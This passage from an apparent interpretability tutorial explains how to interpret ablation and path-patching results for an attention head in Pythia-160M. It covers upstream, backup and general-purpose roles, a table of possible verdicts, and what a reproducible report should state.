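It would be wrong to make the stronger claim that L3Hx is necessary for copying, because the model still copies fairly well without it. It would be premature to call it a previous-token head, because the experimenter has not yet measured where it attends or what it writes. Calling it "the head that feeds the induction heads" would imply that it is the only one, but L3H2, L2H6 and other heads may do the same.

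Tigges and colleagues used a stricter rule when they tracked the IOI circuit through training. They included a head only if it scored above 10% on a test of its supposed function and if ablating it through path patching lowered the logit difference. L3Hx meets something like the second condition but has not been tested for a function, so it would not yet qualify.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also checked what kind of information the S-inhibition heads carry. Removing only the positional information had to lower the logit difference and shift the name movers' attention from the right name to the wrong one. A similar check for L3Hx would change only the identity of the preceding word in the head's output.

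Several things remain unproved, and some are quick to test:

- Where L3Hx attends. If the head does not attend to the preceding token, the "upstream" verdict can survive, but the usual account of what it passes on cannot.
- Whether its effect through the keys is special, or patching any other layer 3 head there also costs about 0.11 nats.
- Whether the interaction is specific to induction heads, or also appears with random groups that cost about 3 nats.
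- Whether other heads can replace it. Removing L3Hx together with L3H2 and L2H6 might do far more damage than removing each alone, in which case 0.14 understates its contribution.
- Whether restoring its output in a corrupted run repairs copying.
- Whether any of this applies to ordinary text, where repetition is less exact.

The second of these matters most, because if patching other layer 3 heads into the keys did just as much damage, we would lose the main evidence for calling L3Hx "upstream".

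### The same head as a backup

Now suppose that removing the five induction heads and L3Hx costs 3.90 nats instead of 3.02. The interaction becomes

$$3.90 - 3.00 - 0.14 = +0.76$$

Ablating L3Hx now raises the loss by 0.14 nats when the induction heads are present and by 0.90 nats when they are ablated too, so it looks like a backup for them. The choice of scale explains only part of this interaction of +0.76 nats, since independent contributions to the log-odds would have given about +0.17.

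If the head only substitutes for the induction heads, the path-patching result should also fall, from 0.11 to nearly zero, because the head would not act through their keys. If it stays at 0.11, the head seems both to feed the induction heads and to have a larger effect without them.

L4H11 could explain that combination if it is a sixth induction head that also reads L3Hx's output. With the other five gone, the model would rely on L4H11, so losing L3Hx would do more damage. L3Hx would then be upstream of a backup, not a backup itself. The experimenter can test this by adding L4H11 to the ablated group. If removing L3Hx then does almost no damage, L3Hx was working through L4H11. If the damage is still about 0.90, L4H11 is not the explanation.

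A positive interaction also does not show which head is the backup. Xu removed the four layer 0 heads that retrieve the secret code, first one at a time and then all together. The individual removals lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, a total of 37, while removing all four together lowered it by 69. The heads can partly compensate for one another, but all four attend to the code in the intact model, so they look more like heads that share the work than like a main head with three backups. "Backup" suits L3Hx better because it does little while the induction heads are working and much more after they are removed.

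The wording of the verdict should depend on a freezing test, in which the experimenter removes the induction heads while holding L3Hx at its normal output. "Compensates for the induction heads" is justified only if the removal raises the loss by more than 3.00 nats, while "matters more when the induction heads are missing" is justified whatever the result.

### The same head as a general-purpose component

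If the joint cost is the original 3.02 but the off-target score is 0.15 instead of 0.02, L3Hx has about seven times the median effect on both copying and verb agreement. It then looks generally useful, and the experimenter can no longer say its role is specific to copying.

The path-patching result still stands, so the induction heads seem to use L3Hx's output. L3Hx could be supplying information about neighboring words that many parts of the model need. A fair wording would be "Copying and verb agreement both depend on L3Hx, and its effect on copying passes largely through induction heads." The head's role in verb agreement does not rule it out of the copying circuit.

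Two tasks are too few to show how general the head is, so the experimenter should test it on more tasks and then measure the loss on ordinary text.

An intervention by Wang shows why it matters to measure loss on ordinary text. Wang used the weights to choose two directions in Pythia-160M's residual stream, then deleted them before every layer and before the final output. This destroyed 95.8% of the induction gain, compared with 3.0% for random pairs of directions. Wang calls the chosen pair "induction-critical". But deleting it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.1 nats, a more than 3,000-fold drop in the typical probability of the correct word, so the pair seems critical to nearly everything this model does. In GPT-2 small, the same method destroyed 92.3% of the gain and raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats. This is better evidence of a special role in copying, though the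 general damage is still large.

### Possible verdicts

The same measurements can lead to seven verdicts:

| Verdict | Results that support it | Test that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The score disappears on held-out prompts, under mean and resample ablation, or after a correction to the code | A corrected ablation gives a clear effect on another fresh set of prompts |
| General-purpose head | The score is unusual for its layer on copying and on several unrelated tasks | With gentler replacement values, only the copying score stays high |
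| Upstream component | The effect is specific to the task, shrinks when later heads are gone, and passes through those heads' inputs | Patching those inputs does nothing, or patching other heads from the same layer does as much |
| Primary component | The head attends to the word to be copied and raises its logit, and removing the head does large, specific damage | The head fails to copy on new sequences, or its effect turns out to come from another head that reads its output |
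| Backup | The head matters little in the intact model and much more after certain heads are removed | The increase disappears on another scale, or after removal of a later head that reads its output |
| Opposing head | Removing the head reliably improves performance, and its output lowers the correct word's logit directly or through a later head | The improvement disappears when the final scaling factor is held fixed |
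| Undecided | The interval is wide, the model rarely succeeds at the task, or two tests conflict | More prompts, a task the model can do, or a test on which the competing explanations disagree |

Measurement error is the first verdict to rule out, because buggy code or poorly chosen prompts can produce results that look like any of the other verdicts. The verdicts can also overlap. For example, a head can be upstream in two circuits and look general-purpose, or it can back up one head while providing input to another.

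A head can be called "opposing" only in relation to a named task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* divides the copy-suppression heads of Pythia-160M into a positive one, L8H9, and a negative one, L9H5, and lists L9H1 as a negative name mover. The two-part rule that Tigges and colleagues used, if read literally, would exclude heads that work against the right answer, because ablating those heads raises the logit difference. Finding them requires a rule that accepts reliable effects in either direction.

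If L3Hx had scored 0.14 with an interval from −0.02 to 0.30, the verdict would have been "undecided", which is a valid result. The later tests would have deserved little trust, and the sensible next step would have been to test the head on more prompts.

### What a report must state

Other researchers can check a verdict only if they can run the same experiment. A report should include:

1. The exact model and checkpoint. It should give the full model name, including "deduped" if that applies, and say whether head numbers start at 0. The training step matters because heads change roles. Tigges and colleagues found that L4H6 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, or roughly steps 1,900 and 14,300 of 143,000. A checkpoint's label can also be wrong. Wang found that the public files for steps 0 and 16,000 of Pythia-2.8B contained the weights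 of the finished model. Publishing a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) would let others confirm that they have the same weights.

2. The prompts themselves, or the code and random seed that produce them. Wang ran the intact Pythia-160M on two separate draws of repeated random tokens. The average loss on the repeat was 7.33 nats with one draw and 9.79 with the other, a difference many times larger than L3Hx's whole effect. In GPT-2 small, the corresponding figures were 0.21 and 0.25. A baseline from someone else's prompts is therefore a poor substitute for running the intact model again.

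3. The details of the ablation. These include the module where the experimenter intervened, the replacement value, the data behind any averages and the positions affected. Wang averages each head's output over positions as well as prompts, which removes any positional information in the output. An average for each position would keep it. Numerical precision can matter too. Xu normally used 16-bit numbers but switched to 32-bit for early checkpoints of Pythia 1B, where some attention values were too small for the 16-bit format.

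4. How the head was chosen. The report should say how many heads the experimenter scored, what rule picked this one, and how many heads the experimenter tried on the held-out prompts, including any that failed.

5. The scores of all 144 heads, with the rule and seeds behind any random controls. A p-value of 0.028 doesn't tell the reader whether the three higher-scoring heads are induction heads or whether a dozen more are just below L3Hx.

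6. The reference heads by number, with the source and criterion for each. "The known induction heads of Pythia-160M" could mean any of three published lists.

7. All four averages behind an interaction. In the original case, the average log-probability is −0.51 for the intact model, −0.65 without L3Hx, −3.51 without the induction heads and −3.53 without all six. A reader can recompute the interaction of −0.12 from these. Results for each prompt are better still, because they allow a proper check on other scales.

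8. The tests that failed or that nobody ran, next to the verdict. For L3Hx, a reader should learn in the same paragraph that the head is probably upstream and that nobody has measured its attention.

Releasing the code covers much of this list, but everyone who runs the code will reproduce any mistake in it. Wang's loading code guards against one such mistake by comparing its query-key and output-value matrices with those the TransformerLens library computes and stopping if they differ. The tests of the ablation hook belong in the released code for the same reason.
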